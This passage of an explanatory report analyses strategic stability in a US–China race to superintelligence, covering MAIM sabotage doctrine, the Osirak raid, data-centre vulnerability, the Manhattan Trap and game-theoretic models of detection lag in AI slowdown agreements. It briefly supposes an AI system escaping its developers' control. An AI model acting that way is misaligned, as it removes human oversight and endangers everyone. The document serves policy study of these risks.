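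### Fear of being struck first

The economist Thomas Schelling described the first problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may think the burglar is about to shoot, the burglar may guess that the householder thinks so, and each new guess gives both men another reason to fire. Schelling called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*.

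A numerical example shows how guessing about a rival's intentions can raise the chance of attack from 10% to 100%. Suppose a government loses 100 if its rival strikes first. Striking first also brings a loss, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, and neither government knows the other's figure. One government in ten would attack in any case. A government facing a 10% chance of attack expects to lose 10 by waiting, so it strikes if its loss from striking first is below 10. That is true of a sixth of the remaining governments, which raises the chance of attack to 25%. Governments whose loss is below 25 then strike too, and the chance rises to 47.5%, then 81%, then 100%.

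If being struck first meant a loss of only 40, the same guessing would stop at a 25% chance of attack. Missile submarines calmed the nuclear rivalry in roughly this way, by making it less disastrous to be struck first. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon considers a premeditated nuclear first strike unlikely even if AI made one more likely to succeed, and worries more about reciprocal fear during an intense crisis.

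Attacks on AI projects only partly fit Schelling's story. The householder who shoots first is safe from the burglar, but a state that destroys its rival's data centres gains little safety, because the rival still has missiles and hackers that can destroy the state's own data centres. Striking first would bring more safety if the rival's most advanced models were running its cyberattacks or tracking enemy submarines, because destroying the models would then partly disarm the rival.

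### Promises a rising power cannot make

States can also attack when they do not fear an imminent attack. Fearon explained why in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and the political scientist Robert Powell generalised the argument in 2006. War is destructive, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a state whose power is growing cannot guarantee that it will honour the settlement once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*.

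Suppose two states have 100 units of benefit to divide this year and another 100 next year. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance next year. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the declining state. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year, fighting will be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to it, so its rival will have no reason to give it anything. The declining state therefore attacks even if its rival offers it all 100 units this year.

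Both states would do better than in a war if the rising state gave up all of this year's benefits and 40 of next year's. The declining state would get 140 instead of 130, and the rising state 60 instead of 50. But nothing would force the rising state to hand over the 40 next year. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 60%, it could still insist on 50 next year, and peace would be worth up to 150 to it. The danger comes from a large, fast shift in power, which a short takeoff would bring.

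Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, apply this reasoning to superintelligence. They argue that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use such a system only for peaceful purposes. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself in advance, since other countries could no longer put pressure on it once it was dominant. It could build its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without that safeguard, but he doubts that it would accept such strict limits.

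Delaney also gives a reason a rival might have less to fear. A state sure to win a confrontation may still have reason to avoid one. A dominant United States might prefer trade with China to a conflict that diverted resources from its own growth, especially if some Chinese warheads could still reach American cities.

Governments don't always act on the fear of decline. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but it held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A state that already had AGI might also attack others to preserve its lead, as Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

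### When an attack pays

A simple condition brings these considerations together. Attacking is better than leaving the rival alone if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the rival wins the race if left alone, *s* is the chance that the attack stops it, *H* is the harm if it wins, and *C* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Dividing both sides by *s* × *H* gives the lowest *p* at which an attack pays. The figures in the table are invented.

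| Situation | *s* | *H* | *C* | Attack pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known site | 0.8 | 100 | 30 | 0.375 |
| An unseen second site | 0.4 | 100 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Defeat is ten times as bad | 0.8 | 1,000 | 30 | 0.0375 |
| Retaliation is severe | 0.8 | 100 | 90 | Never |

In the earlier example of a search for hidden projects, an alarm was 42% likely to be true. If a real project would certainly win, *p* is 0.42, which is above the first threshold, so the government would attack even though the alarm is more likely to be false than true. If a real project had only an even chance of winning, *p* would be 0.21, and the government would do better not to attack.

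The condition compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can also wait and look again. If it could learn for certain whether the 42% alarm was true, it would attack only a real project, for an expected gain of 0.42 × (80 − 30) = 21. Attacking at once gains only 0.42 × 80 − 30 = 3.6. Waiting is better unless there is more than an 83% chance that the later attack would come too late. But if *H* is 1,000, attacking at once is better when that chance is above about 5%.

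So a government that regards defeat as the end of the state has little patience for checking reports. Fearon warns that if people can attribute any power they like to AGI, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. He argues for working out what even a very capable system could not do, which would put an upper limit on *H* in the condition.

### How secrecy pulls both ways

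Concealment protects a project by making an attack less useful. In the table, the second site doubles the threshold for *p*, so a rival government that would have attacked on the 42% alarm now holds back. But concealment also gives the rival a reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

Suppose a government believes its rival has a 30% chance of winning (*p* = 0.3) and knows of only one site, so *s* is 0.8. An attack would be worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24, less than the 30 the government would lose by attacking. It then finds signs that the rival is hiding a second site, so *s* falls to 0.4. If the discovery raises *p* to 0.6, an attack is still worth 24. If *p* rises to 0.8, an attack is worth 32 and the government attacks, which it would not have done if the rival had no hidden site.

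The second site also deters an attack only if the attacker suspects that it exists. A government that does not suspect it will still think *s* is 0.8 and will attack at *p* = 0.42, although the attack is actually worth only 16.8. The hidden site then helps the project survive the attack but does not prevent it. A state might therefore do better to tell its rival that it has other sites without revealing where, as nuclear powers do with their submarines. However, a secret data centre might upset the existing balance that a submarine fleet would protect.

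### What bombing Osirak achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel's government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Historians still dispute whether the raid slowed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue in 2011 that the raid backfired. In her account, Iraq's nuclear weapons work before 1981 was loosely organised and lacked firm political commitment. The reactor was a poor route to a secret bomb, partly because international inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein gave a secret uranium enrichment programme far more money and staff.

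Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam was interested in nuclear weapons before 1981 and might have started a secret programme anyway. The raid closed off the plutonium route, and Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. Much of the disagreement is about what Iraq would have done without the raid, which can't be settled from archives. It is clearer that the raid led Iraq to replace a target everyone could see with ones that outsiders mostly failed to find before the war.

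An attack on an AI project could have a similar effect. The researchers would probably survive, along with copies of the code and weights, and the state would have a strong reason to build its next data centre in secret. *s* would be lower for a second attack than for the first. However, a short delay can matter more in AI than it did in Iraq. Six months was a small part of Iraq's decade-long weapons programme, but it could be most or all of the current American lead over China.

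### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could make the race more stable. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, so no state would expect such a bid to succeed. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this situation and that careful policy could make it safer.

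Delaney breaks the prediction down into three premises, with China in the role of the attacker:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70%. He puts the second at 60% if the first holds, and the third at 60% if both do, so the probability of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements. He also notes that the later premises affect the earlier ones, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. If the estimates are roughly right, MAIM is a serious possibility but far from the default.

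Hendrycks and colleagues imagine states climbing a ladder of increasingly severe attacks:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them |
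| Wider conflict | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

The condition implies that states would probably start low on the ladder. Suppose covert sabotage has only a 30% chance of stopping a project but brings the attacker a loss of only 5, because the victim may never find out who did it. With *H* at 100, sabotage is worthwhile once *p* is above 17%, while bombing the single site is worthwhile only above 37.5%. States would therefore try covert sabotage on weaker evidence than an air strike.

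Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage for the saboteur that a spoiled training run can look like an ordinary failure, but they don't discuss the drawback. Because training often fails for innocent reasons, a developer might blame a rival for its own faults, or miss a warning that the rival meant it to notice. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state can learn from early attacks that it has gone too far, but it can't learn this from an attack it doesn't recognise.

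### How vulnerable data centres are

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect a large AI project for long. No existing defence can shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground data centre would also be hard to cool and even harder to expand. Hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

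Weapons much cheaper than hypersonic missiles can also put a data centre out of action. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted cloud services in the region. The attacks show that data centres are easy to damage. But they were part of a wider war and hit buildings that served ordinary cloud customers, so they don't show that the threat of damage would deter anyone from developing superintelligence. Amazon also advised customers to move their work to other regions, and a well-prepared AI project could move its work too.

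RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr consider this dispersal a major weakness of MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Dispersal matters more if the attacker has to destroy every site. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each site, independently of the others, and the project can continue as long as one survives. The chance of stopping the project is 90% with one site, 59% with five and 12% with 20. With *H* at 100 and *C* at 30, an attack can't be worthwhile if *s* is below 0.3, which takes 12 sites. But a project left with one of its 12 sites would be much slower, and that might satisfy a saboteur who only wanted to delay it.

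Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced projects currently depend on enormous data centres, poorly protected secrets and a fragile supply of chips that a powerful state could interrupt for months or years. They add that fixing all these weaknesses would take time and money away from the race. Both sides could be right at different times. A project is more vulnerable when it depends on fewer large sites, and distributed training could make it less vulnerable.

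### Whether states could see enough

A threat of sabotage works only if the state making it knows when to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to provide much of this knowledge, and think that spying on most companies would take only one unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone. They also write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but the evidence on satellite searches supports this only for very large sites.

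In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state could find a rival's data centres and still misjudge its progress, because a better algorithm can replace much of the hardware. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior American officials and many AI developers. Progress might also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to report it, and they would have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying is also dangerous because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its work too.

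Arnold describes how each kind of mistake could lead to disaster. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude it was about to pull ahead, and set off an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new model design and let China win. If each side knows that the other fears missing something, both may decide to attack first. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear again, though destroying a rival's data centres doesn't remove its ability to retaliate.

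Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would endanger any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it doesn't show that states can now see enough of their rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to encourage states to accept inspections, because a government whose data centres only serve consumers would want to prove that they do. To protect secrets, inspectors might use AI systems that check code and report only whether it complies with the rules. However, the inspections that would help most don't yet exist.

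### The missing threshold

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, the explosion of a nuclear weapon. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point to this as a major difference from MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal does not yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to respond.

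Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a red line at an *intelligence recursion*, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. In their example, 10,000 copies of a model, each working 100 times as fast as a person, design the next generation. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, it would compress a decade of AI development into a year.

Developers hand research over to AI gradually. Delaney imagines the United States increasing its chips and training runs in small steps, so that China never sees a step big enough to justify an attack. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell how far the handover had gone. Even METR, with access to internal evidence, could measure Anthropic's speed-up only roughly, and a foreign intelligence agency would normally have less evidence.

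The time available for a response is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most forecasts allow months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line with a wider safety margin.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the idea that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "devastating", and no state has tried to bring down the whole American power grid. But millions of people would notice such an attack within minutes. In a recursion, states would be unsure both how serious it had to be to justify a response and whether it had happened at all, and the second doubt is harder to tolerate.

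### Sabotage or resilience

The three RAND researchers fear that MAIM would make governments scrutinise each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", a phrase Mazarr quotes from their earlier essay. They predict "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM inverts Cold War logic. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side knew it could not win by striking first, while MAIM relies on each side being able and willing to strike first.

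The RAND researchers also doubt that the threat would stop a determined state. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope to escape one. The threat could even encourage it to go faster, because if it finished before anyone attacked, its new AI might protect it from all later sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that continued would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its hostile intentions, justifying a stronger response. They also want states to reserve the threat for especially dangerous methods such as a recursion. If the rival can tell the methods apart, this answers much of the RAND objection, because a state could keep its ordinary AI industry by giving up only the most dangerous research, and would have much more to lose by continuing.

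Some of MAIM's safeguards could make an attack more tempting. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote areas so that an attack would not endanger a city, but this would also lower *C*. If *C* fell from 30 to 20, an attack on the single known site would be worthwhile at a *p* of 25% instead of 37.5%. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Such an agreement would keep *s* high.

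Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, likewise argue that a more resilient AI industry would deter conflict. An attacker who expects the industry to survive has little reason to strike. But resilience also protects a project that really is bidding for dominance, and concealing data centres would add to the suspicions that Mazarr hopes to calm.

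In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes a wider range of ways to prevent an attack. A state can make success less likely (lowering *s* in the condition), threaten to retaliate (raising *C*), or reassure its rival and reward it for holding back (reducing *p* or *H*). Threats to retaliate are least convincing against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also points out that China might not want to attack, and might prefer to let the Americans go first and learn from them.

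Much of this disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to develop in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would bring total dominance. Attacks would then serve little purpose, and a standing threat to launch them would be the main danger. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that recursive AI development could leave rivals far behind within a year, governments may be tempted to attack regardless of their doctrine, and clear warnings would be better than none.

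People who accept the prediction can reasonably disagree about whether to welcome it. Delaney notes that the choice between MAIM and an unopposed American lead depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how desirable it is for the United States and China to share the future.

### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of an American sprint to superintelligence often compare it to the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for such a project are also reasons to expect a war over it. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. If China and Russia understand it, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival and may attack before it is finished.

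Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions, one of which would have to hold for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals do not grasp what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing for it, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- It can keep its progress secret. They think this is unlikely, because a project of that size uses so much power, equipment and skilled labour.
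- Its rivals believe they have a good chance of winning. The race would then have to be very close, leaving no spare time for safety work.

The third condition involves a trade-off between the danger of attack and the danger of unsafe development. A rival that is only a few months behind has less reason to attack, but developers in a close race have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. As the lead widens, the leader can be more cautious, but the follower has more reason to attack. Spying involves a similar trade-off. A follower that spies successfully keeps up with the leader, so the sprint achieves little, but a follower whose spying fails may turn to force.

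The argument is weaker when its assumptions are only partly true. A government might think superintelligence has a 10% chance of bringing total dominance and a much better chance of bringing ordinary economic gains. It could then have good reasons to compete without giving its rivals enough reason to start a war. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They criticize the more extreme claim that whoever builds superintelligence first will control everyone else.

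Katzke and Futerman also argue that racing is not inevitable. They call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will.

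That low figure depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival's restraint. If it were worth more than 10, each state would prefer to race whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects to control its superintelligence will value racing alone much more highly than one that expects to lose control, so two governments could agree on all the military facts and still disagree about whether they face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma.

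Another of their examples shows how suspicion can make a state build something it considers dangerous. In it, the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, with fatal results. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it were confident enough in Chinese restraint to put that chance below 10%, holding back would be safer.

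## How much delay in detection an agreement can survive

Even when two rivals would both rather hold back, each needs to know how soon it would notice if the other broke its word. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models of this problem in 2026. One gives the longest delay in detection that an agreement to slow down can survive. The other covers the case where each side doubts that its rival will ever stop, and is slow to learn when it has. Both models describe companies that care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

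### When rivals slow down without being forced to

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from a full stop to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. The firms are safe while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm earns more when its own AI improves and less when its rival's does. *Pacing* means developing no faster than safety research can match, and *racing* means developing at the maximum speed.

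The firms' choice depends on how great the danger is. If it is small, they race. Each earns more when both race than when both pace, so neither has any use for an agreement.

When the danger is moderate, either racing or pacing can sustain itself. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too. The threat that any breach will start a permanent race keeps the firms pacing.

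If the danger is great, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even when its rival races, because a short period of safety is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up. Two equally advanced firms could still both keep racing if each is sure that the other will race at all costs. The danger depends only on the most advanced AI, so neither firm would be any safer if it slowed down alone.

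In the formulas, the maximum speed is 1 and safety advances at speed *g*. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The *hazard* λ is the rate at which disasters strike when AI is ahead of safety. If the hazard is constant, the boundaries are:

- only racing if λ < (1 − *g*) × (α − β)
- racing or pacing if λ lies between the two boundaries
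- only pacing if λ > (1 − *g*) × α

The factor 1 − *g* is how much faster racing is than pacing. The first boundary therefore compares the danger with what the firms gain by speeding up together, and the second compares it with what one firm gains by speeding up alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

Firms may never start pacing, even when pacing would sustain itself once begun. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. If the leader does slow down, it lets the follower draw level before the two pace together. A government that sees its lead as a matter of national survival may refuse to give it up.

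### The longest tolerable lag

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays internal for a fixed time *L* before it becomes visible, earns money or creates danger. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains *L* × (1 − *g*) on its rival before the rival can react. The rival then races too, but both have the same top speed, so the cheating firm keeps its lead permanently.

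Four values decide whether cheating pays. Each counts how many time units of current profit a firm's whole future is worth today, with future profits discounted at rate *r*. For a constant hazard they are:

pacing: *P* = 1 ÷ (*r* − *g* × (α − β))

racing together: *R* = 1 ÷ (*r* − α + β + λ)

cheating that nobody ever discovers: *U* = 1 ÷ (*r* − α + β × *g* + λ)

cheating that the rival discovers after *L*: *B* = *U* − (*U* − *R*) × exp(−*L* ÷ *U*)

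If the rival reacts at once, cheating is worth no more than racing together. The longer the lag, the closer its value comes to *U*. In the middle region, the firms keep pacing as long as *B* is no greater than *P*, which gives a maximum lag of

*L*\* = *U* × ln[(*U* − *R*) ÷ (*U* − *P*)]

With *r* = 3 and the other values unchanged, pacing is worth 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4. If λ = 0.75, then *R* = 0.364 and *U* = 0.444, so *L*\* = 0.444 × ln(0.0808 ÷ 0.0444) ≈ 0.27.

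| Hazard λ | Racing together (*R*) | Cheating nobody discovers (*U*) | Maximum lag (*L*\*) | Cheat's lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

These figures come from applying Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and do not appear in their paper. The model's time unit can't be read as a number of months, and the model doesn't resemble the AI industry whether the unit is set to one year or to 30. If one unit were a year, a lag of 0.27 would be just over three months, but firms would value a profit a year away at only 5% of the same profit today. If one unit were 30 years, the discount rate would be an ordinary 10% a year and the lag about eight years, but racing together would raise profits by only about 3% a year.

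The table is more useful for showing how the longest tolerable lag changes with the hazard. Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes that lag about seven times as long. Above 1, an agreement can survive any lag, because cheating isn't worth the risk even if nobody would ever discover it. Below 0.5, no monitoring is fast enough to sustain an agreement. Firms that think the hazard is modest therefore need the quickest detection.

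Faster safety research also lets an agreement survive a longer detection lag. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at a hazard of 0.75, the maximum lag rises from 0.27 to 0.83, because pacing sacrifices less growth and cheating gains a smaller lead. A firm can also shorten the actual lag by revealing its internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the firm.

### Slow news that a rival has stopped

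An agreement can also fail because firms learn too late that their rivals are complying. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop permanently. In the model, only further AI development creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm can see the other stop, a firm that stops at the right point knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

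When one firm stops, its rival keeps working until it learns that it can stop too. If that takes a while, the firm that stopped falls further behind and still faces the danger from its rival's work. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until there is a disaster, even if each would gladly stop if it knew the other had.

The news arrives after a random delay that averages 1 ÷ ω. In the paper's main example the hazard is constant and high enough that both firms would like to stop at once. Racing forever can then sustain itself if ω is below

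*r* × α ÷ (λ − α + β)

With *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this limit is 1/15, or an average delay of 15 time units. That is a long delay, since disaster would strike after one unit of racing on average, and the chance that the news arrives first is only 1 in 16. Even that small chance is enough to justify stopping, because a safe joint stop is worth 10 and racing on is worth only 1.18. Faster news rules out endless racing, though each firm would still rather stop second and may hold out for a while.

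### How faster monitoring can backfire

All this assumes that each firm knows its rival would stop in response. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. They call this type "crazy", but a government that simply doesn't believe in the danger would act the same way. Trust is the probability *p* that a rival is willing to stop. With the same figures and an average delay of two time units, their formulas give three zones:

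- Below 8.7%, nobody ever stops and disaster is certain.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, two willing firms may stop together at the start, or may both race forever.
- Above 17.4%, it pays to stop first if the rival seems likely to hold out, so two willing firms are less likely to race forever. At a trust of 50%, the chance that they do is at most 4.4%.

The percentages are low because the example assigns a high value to a safe stop. Their order and how they change as monitoring improves matter more than their size. Faster news makes stopping first safer, because a willing rival follows sooner, but it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait for that proof, neither will stop.

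The next table shows the value of each choice when trust is 8.3%. The columns for stopping together and waiting for proof assume that a willing rival stops now. The column for stopping first assumes that a willing rival stops only when it learns that the other side has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
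| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When detection is slow, stopping together is slightly better than waiting for proof, so two willing firms can cooperate. At an average delay of 1 time unit, waiting is better, but stopping first is still worse than racing, so cooperation collapses. At 0.5, stopping first is better than racing, and cooperation is possible again. For this level of trust, cooperation fails when the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 time units.

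The recovery is weak at first. At a delay of 0.5, the formula gives an upper bound of 90% on the chance that two willing firms race forever, and removing the delay entirely would only lower that bound to 30%. If trust is below about 4.7%, no one stops even with no delay.

The two papers seem to disagree about monitoring, since in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a shorter detection lag never hurts. But the firms in that model are already pacing and trust each other to respond rationally, so monitoring only exposes cheats. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms have yet to stop, and monitoring lets each wait for the other to go first. Stopping first is more frightening if it can't be undone. A firm that could resume work as soon as it saw its rival racing on would have less to lose by stopping, so negotiators starting from low trust might do better to begin with short, reversible pauses.

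### More than two parties, with different fears

Real agreements would have more than two parties. Fudenberg and Koh's argument works for any number of firms when they assume instant news and full trust, since all the firms see when one stops. With delays, the slowest observer becomes a problem. If four rivals each take three months on average to notice that a firm has stopped, independently of one another, the last of them notices after an average of 6.25 months. Trust also becomes harder to establish with more firms. If each of nine rivals independently has a 90% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all nine are willing is 39%.

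A larger group could be better at catching cheats, because any member that discovers a breach can tell the others. But it would also have more potential cheats to watch, and a hidden project outside the agreement would behave like a firm that never stops.

Both models assume that everyone knows the hazard and agrees on it, but nobody knows it and developers disagree widely about it. Suppose, in the pacing example, that one firm believes λ is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.6. The first would keep to an agreement with a lag of up to 0.61, but the second would cheat if the lag were longer than 0.09, so the less worried firm sets the limit. If that firm believed the hazard was only 0.4, it would race however good the monitoring was. Evidence that convinced it the danger was greater could then help the agreement more than better monitoring would.

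In the models, a disaster makes both firms lose all their profit, but nothing else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society. A state that considers its rival's victory nearly as bad as a disaster might pace less readily, as in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

### Lags that vary and windows that shrink

A fixed lag is a simplification, because detection would depend partly on luck. In the pacing example, the firms can tolerate a longer average delay when the lag is random. At a hazard of 0.75, they can tolerate an average delay of 0.36 if discovery is equally likely at every moment after a breach, compared with a fixed delay of 0.27. A firm that cheats might go undetected for a very long time, but it discounts those distant profits heavily and may not survive to collect them. It also runs a real risk of being discovered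 immediately.

A bigger omission is false alarms, which the model rules out by assuming that every observation is correct. If false alarms occur once every two time units on average and each one starts a permanent race, pacing is worth less and the maximum fixed lag falls from 0.27 to 0.22. The loss would be smaller if the agreement let the parties check an alarm before abandoning the agreement, but checking would add to the delay.

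The time available to respond can also shrink while an agreement is in force. Suppose a secret project would need 12 months to overtake its rivals, and they would need four months to discover it. They would have eight months to respond. If cheaper training cut the project's time to six months, they would have only two, even if they still discovered it in four.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem for two countries. The response window is the time a secret follower needs to catch up, minus the time needed to put a response into effect. As the window shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. With the paper's baseline figures, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. Each month of delay in responding shortens it by about four months, to 14.8 months with a one-month delay and 10.9 with a two-month delay. Halving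 the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The exact durations depend on the assumed costs, but a lag that is short enough today may be too long a year from now.

A cheat might also go faster than the pacing model allows, since the model gives every firm the same top speed. If secret AI doubled the cheat's top speed, the cheat's lead at discovery would be *L* × (2 − 0.5), three times what it would otherwise have been. The pacing model also treats a firm's internal AI models as harmless until the firm releases them. If they could cause a disaster earlier, the cheat would face the risk sooner and have less reason to cheat, but its honest rival would share that risk without knowing it.

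### Projects that nobody finds or that win first

The maximum lag has little meaning for a project that nobody will ever discover. In the middle region, undiscovered cheating is always worth more than pacing, so the firms would not keep an agreement if they were sure they could hide a breach forever. But detection doesn't have to be certain. If rivals discover some breaches immediately and never discover the rest, pacing survives as long as they miss no more than 17% of breaches at a hazard of 0.6, 45% at 0.75 and 77% at 0.9.

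These limits suggest how good a search for hidden projects would need to be. If the search missed 30% of them, the agreement would not survive at a hazard of 0.6. At a hazard of 0.75 it could survive, provided the search found the other 70% within about 0.11 time units. A potential cheat would act on its own estimate of the odds of detection, so a government that keeps its detection methods completely secret may catch more cheats but deter fewer.

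An agreement is harder to sustain if a hidden project could win before anyone discovers it. In the pacing model nobody ever wins, and the honest firm keeps earning money while behind. If the cheat could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the threat to race would come too late to matter. Only fear of a disaster would restrain the cheat, and the hazard would have to be above 1 in the example, because the prize would be larger than the model's permanent lead.

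The important quantity is then the chance of discovering a secret project before it finishes. Suppose the project needs six months and discovery is equally likely at every moment. If discovery takes three months on average, the chance of catching the project in time is 86%. The chance falls to 39% if discovery takes a year on average, and to 22% if it takes two years, which is about as long as the shortest of the historical intelligence errors lasted.

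In the simple extension of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, a rival keeps its promise only if the chance of catching a breach in time is greater than its enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, the agreement survives if detecting a six-month project takes less than 8.7 months on average. With an enmity of 0.9, the limit is 2.6 months. If AI sped up research enough for the project to finish in three months, both limits would halve.

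## What current plans and agreements do about hidden projects

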